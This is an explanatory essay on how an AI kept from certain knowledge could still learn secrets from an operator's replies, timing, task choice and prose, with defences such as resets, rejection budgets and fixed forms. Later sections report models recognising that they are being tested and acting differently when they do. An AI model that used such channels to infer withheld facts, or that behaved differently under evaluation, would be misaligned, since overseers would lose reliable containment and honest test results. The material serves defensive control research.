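An operator can reveal information without stating it. Sending the same task again shows that the first answer failed. A request for clarification shows which part the operator doubted, and a long delay may mean that someone had to ask the client. *Securing interactive programs* (2012) gives a message's presence one security label and its content another. Programs that are secure when input is guaranteed to arrive can, without that guarantee, leak whether it arrived. When several programs run at once, such leaks can grow until they reveal a whole secret.

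An AI can also learn from when the replies stop. A program that produces one result at the end can leak one bit by failing to finish. *Securing Interactive Programs*, a talk summary from TU Darmstadt, states that if a program produces results along the way, there is no fixed limit on how much it can leak through how far it gets. An operator who can stop after any of 1,500 replies can convey up to 10.6 bits by choosing when to stop.

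| What the AI may get back | Possible replies | Most that one reply can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1 bit |
| Accept, reject or silence | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of eight stock comments | 8 | 3 bits |
| Accept or reject, at any minute in the next hour | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| A written comment of 100 bytes | 256<sup>100</sup> | 800 bits |

In the fourth row, the timing of a reply can carry almost six times as much information as the verdict, unless a program holds every reply until the hour ends.

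### What a long conversation can carry

Suppose each reply is one of *m* options, with silence and timing included in the count. The AI's first output can't depend on any reply, its second can depend only on the first reply, and so on. Once we fix the AI's program and its random choices, the list of replies therefore determines the entire conversation. After *n* replies there are at most

*m<sup>n</sup>* possible transcripts,

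however cleverly the AI plays, so the conversation can carry at most *n* log₂ *m* bits. The capacity limit for a single query then applies to the whole conversation as if it were one long view.

The same limit appears in statistics. An analyst who keeps testing new hypotheses on the same data, choosing each based on earlier results, can end up with one that fits only the quirks of that data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the probability of this by counting. Suppose any hypothesis chosen without seeing the data has a probability of at most *β* of fitting only its quirks. If the analyst has received *k* bits about the data, those bits could have led to at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> hypotheses, and adding up their probabilities gives at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>*β*. The same bound applies to an AI trying to guess an access code.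 If its chance starts at 2<sup>−60</sup>, 40 yes-or-no replies raise it to at most 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million.

As with a single query, a low average leak gives much weaker protection. Dwork and colleagues note that *k* bits of mutual information can raise an event's probability from *δ* to *k*/(2 log₂(1/*δ*)). With 10 bits and the same access code, that probability is 1 in 12.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that limits of the stronger kind add up over a conversation, provided that the limit for each step holds whatever happened in the earlier steps. An operator can therefore keep a running total, adding 10 bits for a choice from a menu of 1,024 tasks and one bit for each verdict. A limit meets the condition if it comes from counting the possible replies, but not if it comes from measuring how much past replies happened to reveal.

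### Better questions

Suppose the world is in one of 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) equally likely states, and the operator answers yes-or-no questions. If the AI asks whether the world is in one particular state, the answer is almost certainly no, and the average leakage is about 0.00002 bits. An operator who measured 20 such questions would find a total of about 0.0004 bits. But if each question splits the remaining states in half, each answer leaks one bit, and the AI knows the exact state after 20 replies. The replies have the same format in both cases, and the operator could not have predicted the larger leak from the earlier measurement, only from the number of possible replies, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2<sup>20</sup> states.

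Sabelfeld describes a similar attack on an electronic wallet. A shop's program is allowed to check whether the wallet holds enough for a purchase and, if it does, to take the money. An attacker who sets the prices can start with half the largest possible balance, then try a quarter, then an eighth. Each permitted check reveals one binary digit of the balance. Similarly, an AI could learn a firm's budget to the dollar by proposing routes at well-chosen costs and seeing which ones the operator calls too expensive.

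In these examples the AI doesn't need to adapt its queries, because it could ask for the 20 binary digits of the state in a fixed order. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) gives a case where adapting matters. One of *N* envelopes holds a slip of paper with a secret bit, and each of the others holds a note identifying that envelope. An observer who can read a note before choosing the next envelope needs to open at most two, while one who has to list the envelopes in advance may need to open *N* − 1.

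To measure such an observer, Köpf and Basin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, write out each attack strategy as a complete record of what the attacker would do after every possible answer. The measure is the uncertainty that remains after *n* interactions, which for the best possible strategy is

*U*(*n*) = min<sub>*σ*</sub> *H*(*W* | the replies to strategy *σ* after *n* turns).

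With a million states, *U*(20) is zero if the AI may ask any yes-or-no question, but 19.9996 bits if it may ask only about single states. An operator can therefore gain a lot by restricting what the AI may ask, provided the restriction covers every question.

Boreale and Pampaloni prove that finding *U*(*n*) is hard in general, even for one yes-or-no question and a one-bit secret. Their proof builds a system that reveals the secret only when the question encodes a solution to a logic puzzle, so deciding whether any question leaks is as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. A clerk's approval software could also leak a secret only in an odd case that ordinary testing never reaches.

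The other main result, which sounds more reassuring, is that a non-adaptive observer can learn anything an adaptive one can by asking every question the adaptive strategy might have used, each as many times as the strategy has steps. In one example, an attacker wants to find a patient among ten hospital records. The attacker learns 2.45 bits from two questions when the second depends on the first answer, and 2.92 bits from three fixed questions about postcode, discharge date and age.

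So when there are only three possible questions, testing the fixed ones is nearly enough. The depot AI can choose among 19,958,400 round trips, and an AI that writes free text has far more possible outputs. For these systems, the result does not rule out adaptivity making an enormous difference to speed.

Boreale and Pampaloni prove that, with unlimited questions, an observer who chooses each question based on earlier replies and one who fixes all the questions in advance can learn the same amount. Two world states stay indistinguishable only if every possible question gets the same replies, with the same probabilities, in both. Random noise in the replies only delays the observer in telling other states apart. The theorem assumes that the secret stays the same and that each reply depends only on the secret and the current question. A human operator who tires or changes their mind won't satisfy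 these assumptions exactly.

### A leak that no fixed list of inputs reveals

Feedback can also open a leak in a program that looks perfectly secure. In 1990 J. Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson described a system with this fault. Here is a version in which a program stands between the operator and the AI:

```
repeat:
    x = random 0 or 1
    show x to the operator
    y = operator's reply, 0 or 1
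    send x XOR y to the AI
```

XOR gives 0 if the two digits match and 1 if they differ. If the operator writes down all the replies in advance, the AI sees only random digits, whatever the replies are. But an operator who sees *x* before choosing *y* can make the AI receive either digit, and so can use the program to send it a message without error, one bit per round.

Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, compare this with a version that has the same instructions but is secure because it reads *y* before it outputs *x*.

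An honest person can cause such a leak by accident. Clark and Hunt retell an example from David Sands in which a website takes Alice's credit card number and gives her a special-offer code to enter later. The code is her card number, encrypted. When she enters it, the site decrypts it and sends the card number to Bob. An operator who copies a reference number from the firm's booking system into a reply could be leaking information in the same way.

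The hidden information in these cases is the rule by which a person chooses their replies. O’Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, call this rule a user strategy and define noninterference in terms of it. Let *σ* be the AI's strategy, and let *ω* and *ω′* be any two strategies of the operator. If *Views*(*σ*, *ω*) is the set of things the AI might see when they play against each other, the program is secure when

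*Views*(*σ*, *ω*) = *Views*(*σ*, *ω′*).

A second version of the definition covers programs that make random choices, and it compares probabilities instead of sets. Neither version covers timing unless the designer adds the clock to what the users can see.

Clark and Hunt prove that if a deterministic program leaks nothing for any fixed list of inputs, it leaks nothing for any strategy, so nobody has to check every possible strategy. Intuitively, the operator could have predicted everything such a program would show them, so watching it gives them no new way to signal. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep randomness out of the software between the operator and the AI, or at least to hide the random values from the operator until after the reply.

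Feedback also complicates measurement. Suppose the AI picks one of 1,024 routes at random, and the operator confirms by repeating its number. The operator's messages and the AI's view now share 10 bits of mutual information, but those bits came from the AI. Mário Alvim, Miguel Andrés and Catuscia Palamidessi proposed measuring only what flows the other way. Their measure, which *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) sets out, is directed information:

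*I*(*X<sup>n</sup>* → *Y<sup>n</sup>*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I*(*X<sup>i</sup>*; *Y<sub>i</sub>* | *Y*<sup>*i*−1</sup>).

Here *X<sup>i</sup>* stands for the operator's private inputs up to turn *i*, *Y<sub>i</sub>* for what the AI receives at that turn, and *Y*<sup>*i*−1</sup> for everything it received earlier. In the example the sum is zero because the AI already had the number. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes directed information as mutual information minus the dependence of each input on earlier outputs. The distinction matters when the operator's inputs develop during the conversation. If the only secret is a world state that was fixed beforehand and that the AI can't affect, ordinary mutual information between that state and the whole transcript is the right measure.

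### Letting the AI choose what it learns

Every measure so far limits how much the AI learns, but an operator may also care about who picks the facts. Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced, takes that choice away from the observer. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, give an example that fits on one line:

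```
if x then y = declassify(z)
```

The program copies a secret *z* to a public variable *y* when *x* is true. An attacker who can set *x* controls whether the program releases the secret, while one who can't set *x* but can get some other secret copied into *z* controls which secret the program releases.

For a knowledge-restricted AI, let *K<sub>σ</sub>*(*w*) be the set of world states it can't rule out after playing strategy *σ* in world *w*. Robustness requires

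*K<sub>σ</sub>*(*w*) = *K<sub>σ′</sub>*(*w*) for any two strategies *σ* and *σ′*.

An operator who answers the AI's questions breaks this rule almost by definition, since an AI that asks about the cargo learns something different from one that asks about the runways. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a minimal example, *p* = *u* × *s*, where *s* is secret and the attacker sees *p* and controls *u*, as the AI controls its question. The attacker learns nothing about *s* if *u* is 0, but can read *s* by setting *u* to 1.

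Plain verdicts also break the rule, because the AI chooses which route the verdict is about. A policy of withholding the real distances until the AI's method has worked on invented ones breaks it too, because the AI can influence when that happens. Ahmadian gives a similar example of a program that keeps a secret until 2042 but takes the current year from its caller.

Some replies remain safe, such as the length of the AI's route calculated from the released distances. The operator can also decide before the session which further facts to release and when. For example, the operator could send the list of closed runways at noon whether or not the AI has asked for it.

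Robustness does not limit how much the AI learns, however. An operator who sends the AI a complete atlas before it has produced any output still satisfies the rule. The rule is useful alongside a limit on bits, because a one-bit limit is much less reassuring when the AI chooses which bit it learns.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable systems fail the strict rule, and they allow exceptions through endorsement, an explicit decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. An operator might check each of the AI's questions against a list of approved topics and endorse those that pass. Endorsement doesn't reduce what the answers reveal, but it shows reviewers where to look. Kanniwadi and Myers give a computer-checked proof that, under suitable programming rules, an attacker who can interfere at any moment is no more powerful than one who can act only at the points of release and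 endorsement, so reviewers can concentrate on those points.

Endorsement can also let someone use a secret they don't know. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a password checker that endorses whatever guess it receives. If faulty or malicious code passes it the stored password as the guess, someone who doesn't know the password gets in. A planner that works with references could easily do the same. Suppose the operator's software releases extra facts to anyone who supplies an access code, and the code is in the store as `code_0`. If the AI supplies that reference, the software substitutes the real code and the check succeeds, although the AI has never seen the code.

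The remedy is transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Cecchetti and colleagues combine this with robust declassification and call the result nonmalleable information flow. In their other main example, Bob wins a sealed-bid auction by submitting Alice's bid plus one, without learning what she bid. The rule blocks this because Bob couldn't have read the number he submitted. For the AI, applying such checks in practice means running them on the text it wrote, before any software fills in the references.

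### A month of accepting and rejecting

Suppose an AI produces 50 answers a day and the operator tells it only whether each was accepted. At one bit per reply, that comes to 1,500 bits over 30 days. This is nearly twice the 792 bits that the complete table of exact distances can hold, and a limit that high can't guarantee that a 60-bit access code stays secret. To keep the AI's chance of guessing the code below one in a million, the operator can send at most 40 replies, fewer than the 50 it sends each day.

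An AI that submitted answers with an even chance of rejection would learn a full bit from each verdict. The leak measured from the records may be much lower. If the operator rejects one answer in a hundred, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, or 121 bits a month, but that figure covers only the answers the AI happened to give.

Dwork and colleagues suggest a way to turn rare rejections into a firm limit. Their program Thresholdout lets an analyst check results against held-out data. When the data agree with what the analyst already has, the analyst learns little more than that. Each disagreement uses up one unit of a budget, and when the budget runs out, the program stops answering. The operator can likewise stop for the month at the 20th rejection. The number of possible transcripts is then

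Σ<sub>*i*=0</sub><sup>20</sup> (1,500 choose *i*) ≈ 2<sup>150</sup>,

so the AI receives at most about 150 bits, a tenth of the original figure, even if it tries to provoke rejections. At the usual rate there would be about 15 in a month, so an honest AI would normally be able to finish.

### Forgetting, batching and stopping

The operator has several other ways to cut the total. The table counts only verdicts, and assumes that timing reveals nothing.

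| Countermeasure | Most that one copy of the AI receives in the month | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 bits | Nothing |
| Stop after 20 rejections | 150 bits | Work may end early |
| Report only how many of each day's 50 answers passed | 170 bits | The AI can't tell which answers were wrong |
| Restore a saved copy every night | 50 bits | The AI repeats old mistakes, and the operator has to explain the job again |
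| Restore a saved copy, but let it read the previous copies' notes | 1,500 bits | The inconvenience of resetting, with no guaranteed saving |
| Fix the tasks in advance and send no verdicts | 0 bits | No corrections and no urgent jobs |

Batching alone helps only a little. If the operator collects 50 answers and returns 50 separate verdicts at the end of the day, the AI still receives 50 bits. It can't adapt until the next day, but the envelopes show that two rounds are sometimes enough. Batching does reduce what the AI can learn from timing, since one delivery replaces 50. Reporting only the number of accepted answers helps more, because there are just 51 possible totals, or 5.7 bits a day.

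With a nightly reset, each copy's chance of guessing the 60-bit code is at most 2<sup>−10</sup>, and the chance that any of the month's 30 copies guesses it is at most about 3 percent. If a single copy remembered everything, there would be no useful limit on its chance of guessing the code. Resetting after every ten verdicts would lower the limit for the month's 150 copies combined to about one in 7.5 trillion.

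Notes, files and stored code can carry information past a reset, just as further training can. A note can't contain more information about the world than its writer had received, but notes accumulate, so the copy on the last day could have nearly everything the copies have received. The operator can limit this by letting each copy leave only one of 1,024 preset messages for the next. Each copy then starts with at most 10 bits from its predecessors and can have at most 60 by evening.

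The operator also remembers what earlier copies of the AI wrote, and may word the next task differently because of it. This influence reaches the next copy through the task description, so it can carry no more information than the description can. A fixed menu of tasks therefore limits it, but free text mostly doesn't.

Ahmadian proves that if a policy never withdraws access to something the observer already knows, then security against an observer with perfect memory implies security against those who forget. Under such a policy, an operator can design for an AI that remembers everything and treat resets as extra protection. If the policy does withdraw access, as when a client leaves and its data should become secret again, the guarantee depends on the AI having forgotten that data.

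Copies running at the same time raise the same problem as notes. O'Neill and colleagues assume that users with the same clearance may collaborate, and so treat them as one user who knows everything any of them knows. Ten copies that each receive 50 verdicts a day and share a folder should therefore count as one AI receiving 500 bits a day, or 15,000 a month. They can divide the questions among themselves so no single copy's conversation looks unusual. An operator who wants to count them separately has to keep them apart, which includes never pasting one copy's answer into another's task.

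## When the AI combines queries with what it already knows

Resetting an AI, separating its copies and limiting the number of replies reduce what the AI receives, but they don't limit what it concludes from a message that the operator meant to send. An AI that has memorised the coordinates of the world's cities may be able to use the 66 distances between the air-freight firm's 12 depots to work out where they are, even if the operator followed the release policy exactly.

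An AI that combines queries with what it already knows is an inferential adversary. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from a security adversary, which tries to make a system produce a specific forbidden output and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to learn the answer to a forbidden question. It can do this using only permitted outputs, and its success is a matter of degree. The paper considers people who question an AI. When the AI is the observer, it learns from the operator's messages instead. It needs no bad intentions, because drawing conclusions from a task description is part of doing the task well.

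### Background knowledge that turns a release into a disclosure

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this standard against every observer. Suppose a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who already knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can then work out her height, even if she isn't in the database.

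The same could happen with the depots. Suppose the AI's training data included a note that the code to a door is the longest distance between any two of the firm's depots, plus 1,204. The note alone doesn't reveal the code, and the table of distances has nothing to do with doors, but an AI that has both can work out the code.

Dwork and Naor's proof constructs a note like this for any secret. Let *w* be what the release allows an observer to learn, and let *y* be a secret of *ℓ* bits. A randomness extractor, a standard tool in cryptography, combines *w* with a random seed *s* to produce *r*, a string of *ℓ* bits that looks random to anyone who doesn't know *w*. The note is

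*z* = (*s*, *y* XOR *r*).

On its own, the note reveals almost nothing, because *r* scrambles every bit of *y*. But an observer who has also seen the release can calculate *r* from *w* and *s* and use it to unscramble *y*.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Nobody can easily guess *w* in advance. No value of *w* has a probability above 2<sup>−(3*ℓ*+*Υ*)</sup>, where *Υ* is a safety margin.
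- With probability at least 1 − *γ*, there is a secret of *ℓ* bits to expose.
- The release alone lets an observer find a secret with probability at most *μ*.

An observer with both the note and the release then succeeds more often than one with only the note. The difference in probability is at least

1 − (*γ* + *μ* + *ε* + 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>),

where *ε* measures how far *r* is from truly random. For a 60-bit code and an *ε* of about one in a million, *w* has to carry about 220 bits. The exact table of distances carries roughly 250 for an AI that has no map, so it would be enough. A second version of the theorem covers releases that are only approximately right, so adding noise is not a general remedy.

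Dwork and Naor conclude that the obstacle is the need for the database to be useful. Encryption can meet a similar standard because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, but the user of a database may also be the adversary. A knowledge-restricted AI is in the same position as that user, because it needs the distances for its task but must not learn too much from them.

The theorem proves that such background knowledge exists, but not that any particular observer has it, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". An AI's developers can keep the note, and much else, out of its training data, so the theorem gives them a reason to restrict its background knowledge as well as its queries.

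Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala reached a similar conclusion in 2011 without a specially constructed note. Their "no free lunch" theorem proves that nobody can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without making assumptions about how the data arose. If a release lets an observer tell several possible databases apart, it also reveals a secret to an observer with certain beliefs. For example, the operator may be allowed to reveal whether a route crosses mountains. This seemingly harmless fact can reveal the cargo to an AI that correctly believes that only vaccine firms fly over mountains.

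Dalenius's goal closely resembles noninterference, and *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) describes both as too strong for most real situations. Dwork and Naor instead recommend differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one person's record. This suits a survey of many people, but it doesn't help much with the depots, because their location is not one record among thousands.

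### Leaks about facts that no message mentions

When two secrets are correlated, a program that leaks one may also leak information about the other, even if it never handles the other. Bordenabe and Smith call this Dalenius leakage in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*.

*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with one-letter passwords, each A, B or C. A man uses the same password for Facebook and Twitter, and has to change the Facebook one. An onlooker then glimpses a letter that is not the new password. If the man chose the new password at random from all three letters, the glimpse reveals nothing about his Twitter password. But if Facebook made him choose a different letter from before, the onlooker's chance of guessing his Twitter password rises from one-third to one-half. The old letter can't be the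 new password, so it is always one of the two letters the onlooker might glimpse. Similarly, if an operator never sends the same task two days running, today's task reveals something about yesterday's.

Capacity still limits this kind of leak. Let *Z* be any fact that is connected to the AI's view only through the world state *W*. For every view *q* and every value *z*,

P(*q* | *z*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w* | *z*) P(*q* | *w*) ≤ max<sub>*w*</sub> P(*q* | *w*),

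because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Adding up the largest probability for each view therefore gives no more for *Z* than for *W*, so the Bayes capacity limits the leakage about both. The limit for a fixed menu of tasks therefore covers even facts that the operator has never heard of. Bordenabe and colleagues extend such limits to programs that change data as well as reveal it. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) gives an exact formula for the leakage between two particular variables.

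A release policy provides no such limit, because how much follows from the listed facts depends on what the AI already knows.

### Finding the depots on a map

Suppose the AI has a gazetteer (a list of places with their coordinates) that covers 10,000 cities, and each depot is in one of them. Identifying which 12 of the 10,000 cities have depots takes about 131 bits. Matching each city to its number in the table raises the total to about 159 bits.

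| | Exact distances | Distances rounded to 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated information in the table | 252 bits | 113 bits |
| Proven limit | 792 bits | 356 bits |
| Needed to identify 12 of 10,000 cities | 159 bits | 159 bits |
| Needed to identify 12 of 500 airports | 107 bits | 107 bits |

The estimates in the first row count only the 21 numbers that determine all the distances, at 12 bits each for the exact table and about 5.4 for the rounded one. The exact table contains far more information than an AI with a gazetteer needs to identify the depots, so an operator should assume that the AI can identify them.

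Four depots would probably be enough. Suppose cities were spread evenly over the globe, one per 51,000 square kilometres, and the depots were about 2,000 km apart. The exact distance between two depots would fit about 2,400 ordered pairs of cities. Adding a third depot, which must be at the right distance from both of the others, would leave about 0.1 false matches on average. A fourth would lower that to about two in a million. Real depots may be some distance from the city centres listed in a gazetteer, so the AI would have to allow for errors and use more of the table.

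An AI without a gazetteer can't do this. It can work out the shape of the network and the size of the planet, but not where on the globe the network is, because the same table would describe the same pattern anywhere.

When the distances are rounded, it is uncertain whether the AI can identify the cities. By the estimate in the table, the rounded distances reveal 113 bits, which is too few to identify 12 of 10,000 cities, so they are plausibly safe. But the only proven limit is 356 bits, which would be more than enough. The estimate is also probably too low, because each depot appears in 11 distances, which together locate it more precisely than one or two would.

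The same search gives a less reassuring result. With rounded distances, about 240,000 ordered pairs of cities would fit the first two depots, and about 110,000 sets of three would fit the first three. Each further depot would cut the number by a factor of four or more, leaving less than one false match on average for all 12. Real cities cluster, which makes false matches more common, but some of these would only swap a town for its neighbour, so the AI would still learn the country. The AI would also need fewer bits if it knew that the firm used only 500 particular airports. To hide the locations, an operator would do better to use an AI trained without maps than to rely on rounding.

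### Learning a city from its distances

Language models have solved a similar puzzle. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine hints from different training documents to recover a fact that developers had removed from the data. They replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with labels such as "City 50337", and trained 10 copies of GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between these cities and known ones. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden ones. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

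No training example revealed what the hidden cities were. When asked, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. Asked to choose a food eaten in the hidden city, they gave the right answer a probability of 57 percent, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Another experiment shows that a model can learn a pattern even when no single example is very informative. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell which coin a model had seen from the probabilities it gave, for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. An AI trained on its old queries could pick up an operator's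 habits in the same way.

The depot table is harder in one respect, because it gives distances only between unnamed places. The models also learned about the cities in training, whereas an operator sends the depot table in a prompt. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. But they didn't let it reason step by step, as present-day models do at length. An AI that can run programs could also use a few lines of code to search a gazetteer for places that fit the distances.

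Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Later work has found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained to choose the riskier of two options and could then report that they were risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that other training data show to be reliable. A developer who plants false facts in the training data to confuse an AI therefore can't assume that it will absorb them as readily as true ones.

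### What writing reveals about its author

A task description in prose also contains clues about its writer. In 2023 Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer an author's age, location and occupation from indirect clues, as *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) recounts. For example, someone who mentions snow in July probably lives in the southern hemisphere.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify who wrote anonymised text. They chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, summarised each user's posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then identified 226 of them, or 67 percent. When it gave a name, it was right 90 percent of the time, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent also identified an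 estimated 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their real identity are probably easier to find than most users.

The agents needed a source of candidates as well as the text. In another experiment, a fixed collection of LinkedIn profiles supplied the candidates, serving the same purpose as the gazetteer. The researchers set the system to guess only when it was confident enough that 99 percent of its guesses would be right. At that setting, it identified 4.4 percent of the users by choosing the most similar profile, and 45.1 percent when a model reasoned about the best few candidates. An AI that reasons well can therefore learn much more from the same background knowledge.

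A knowledge-restricted AI with no list of people can't name its operator. It may still infer the operator's age or profession if it knows how different people write, and it may notice that two messages have the same author. A fixed form prevents this because the operator writes no prose.

Numbers computed from a text can reveal facts about its author, so they are not a safe substitute for the text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the ages of 300 authors from values in a language model's internal memory, without access to their writing. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for guessing the median age every time. An operator who passes on another model's internal data should assume that it reveals as much as the original text.

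### Recognising a test

An AI can also infer that it is being tested without being told. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did best, so later models can probably do better still. On an earlier collection, Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks.

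An operator might not think of some of the clues. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, all the models used as judges rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural-looking. The identity of the model that wrote the answers accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the scores for real conversations, although it has nothing to do with whether a conversation is a test.

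These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, but a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment test. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. Like the agent that recognised AISI's sandbox, it had to know how people test AI to make that guess.

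An AI that has never read about such tests couldn't name one, but it might still notice that its tasks come in two styles and treat them differently, without knowing what the difference means.

Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

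### Excluding one fact and keeping the rest

Developers might try to prevent these inferences by building an AI that doesn't think about certain things. Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) describes an AI that would not model some part of reality, such as human minds, or would model it only crudely. At the time, nobody had investigated how to build such an AI, and Yudkowsky explains why it would be difficult.

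Suppose we want an AI to predict everything well except the contents of your basement. Those contents affect many other things. A freezer, for example, affects your electricity bill and what you buy at the shops. An AI trained to predict these things would probably develop something that worked like a model of your basement, even if it wasn't technically one. Deleting the part labelled "basement" would not remove it.

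Mathematics has the same problem. Suppose a good mathematician must never find out whether 333 is prime. Its digits add up to 9, so a common rule shows that it is divisible by 9. Multiplying 3 by 111 also shows that it isn't prime. The mathematician would have to avoid both of these calculations and every other one that reveals the answer.

Yudkowsky accepts that most practical uses would not require an AI to be perfectly ignorant of one thing while perfectly predicting everything else. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dual-use biology fit this more modest aim.

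Even a list of theorems to prove contains clues about the world. A superintelligent AI might ask why it had received these theorems and not others. People choose theorems that interest them or serve some purpose, so the selection is evidence about the people who made it. With enough clues, the AI might conclude that it was an AI in training on a planet like Earth. Mathematicians also look for hidden causes behind patterns, much as scientists do, so an AI that learns mathematics may also gain some skill at science.

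The opposing view is that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without generalising to anything else. Wondering where a theorem came from usually doesn't help to prove it, so training an AI only to prove theorems may never produce the habit. AlphaZero mastered chess without learning anything about the people who invented it. This argument is convincing for traditional mathematics but weaker for theorems that encode calculations about the real world, such as how a particular language model would answer a question, because knowledge of the world would help with the proof. Developers can avoid part of the problem by letting the AI find its own theorems, as Ota and colleagues' agent does.

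### Information censorship and its cost

If developers can't prevent inference entirely, they can try to limit how far it goes. Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit that counts only forbidden conclusions. Let *A* be the set of those conclusions, *p*(*a*) the probability that the AI gives to conclusion *a* beforehand, and *p*(*a* | *h*) the probability after it has seen the messages *h*. The leakage is the average over all possible *h* of

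Σ<sub>*a*∈*A*</sub> *p*(*a* | *h*) log₂(*p*(*a* | *h*)/*p*(*a*)).

Suppose the AI thinks its operator is equally likely to be in any of eight cities, and only the true city is a forbidden conclusion. By this measure, a message leaks 3 bits if it makes the AI certain of the true city, and nothing if it makes the AI certain of a wrong one. Mutual information would count both messages.

The condition called information censorship requires this leakage to be at most *ε* for any *k* interactions and any beliefs in a specified collection. If the collection includes every possible set of beliefs, even a yes-or-no message can leak a whole bit. To justify a smaller collection, the developer needs a reliable record of what the AI already knows.

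Even if each message leaks at most *ε*, *k* messages together can leak more than *kε*. Suppose the operator sends a random digit, 0 or 1, on Monday, and on Tuesday sends the XOR of that digit and a secret digit. Each message alone is random, but together they reveal the secret. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a limit of *kε* plus a term for how the messages depend on each other, and in this example that term accounts for the entire leak. An operator who counts possible messages avoids underestimating the leak, because each digit counts as one bit from the start.

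One way to satisfy the condition is to send the real message only some of the time and a blank one otherwise. If the limit is *ε* bits and the most revealing message would leak *L* bits, the operator sends the real message with probability *t* = *ε*/*L*, or always if *L* is less than *ε*. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this multiplies the messages' average usefulness by *t*. If *L* is 10 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, only one real message in 100 gets through.

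They also prove that under any method of information censorship, a message's usefulness, measured as how much the recipient learns about a question they want answered, can't exceed *ε* plus two other quantities. The first is how uncertain someone who knew the forbidden answer would still be about the useful one. The second is how much the message supports permitted conclusions about the forbidden question. In the depot example, anyone who knows where the depots are can work out the shortest round trip, so the first quantity is zero. It is much larger for a general method of planning routes, because knowing where one firm's depots are tells you little about how to write a good route-planning program.

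## Testing for leaks by changing only the hidden fact

A proof applies to a real system only if the software does what the proof assumes, and software often doesn't. Cebere, Erb and colleagues tested 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations of the promised guarantees (*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, 2026). They ran programs on pairs of datasets that differed in one person's record, using the same random numbers for both. If a step that should have ignored the data gave different results, the program had a leak.

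An operator can test for noninterference by building two worlds that agree on every permitted fact but differ in a hidden one, running the whole system on both, and comparing what reaches the AI.

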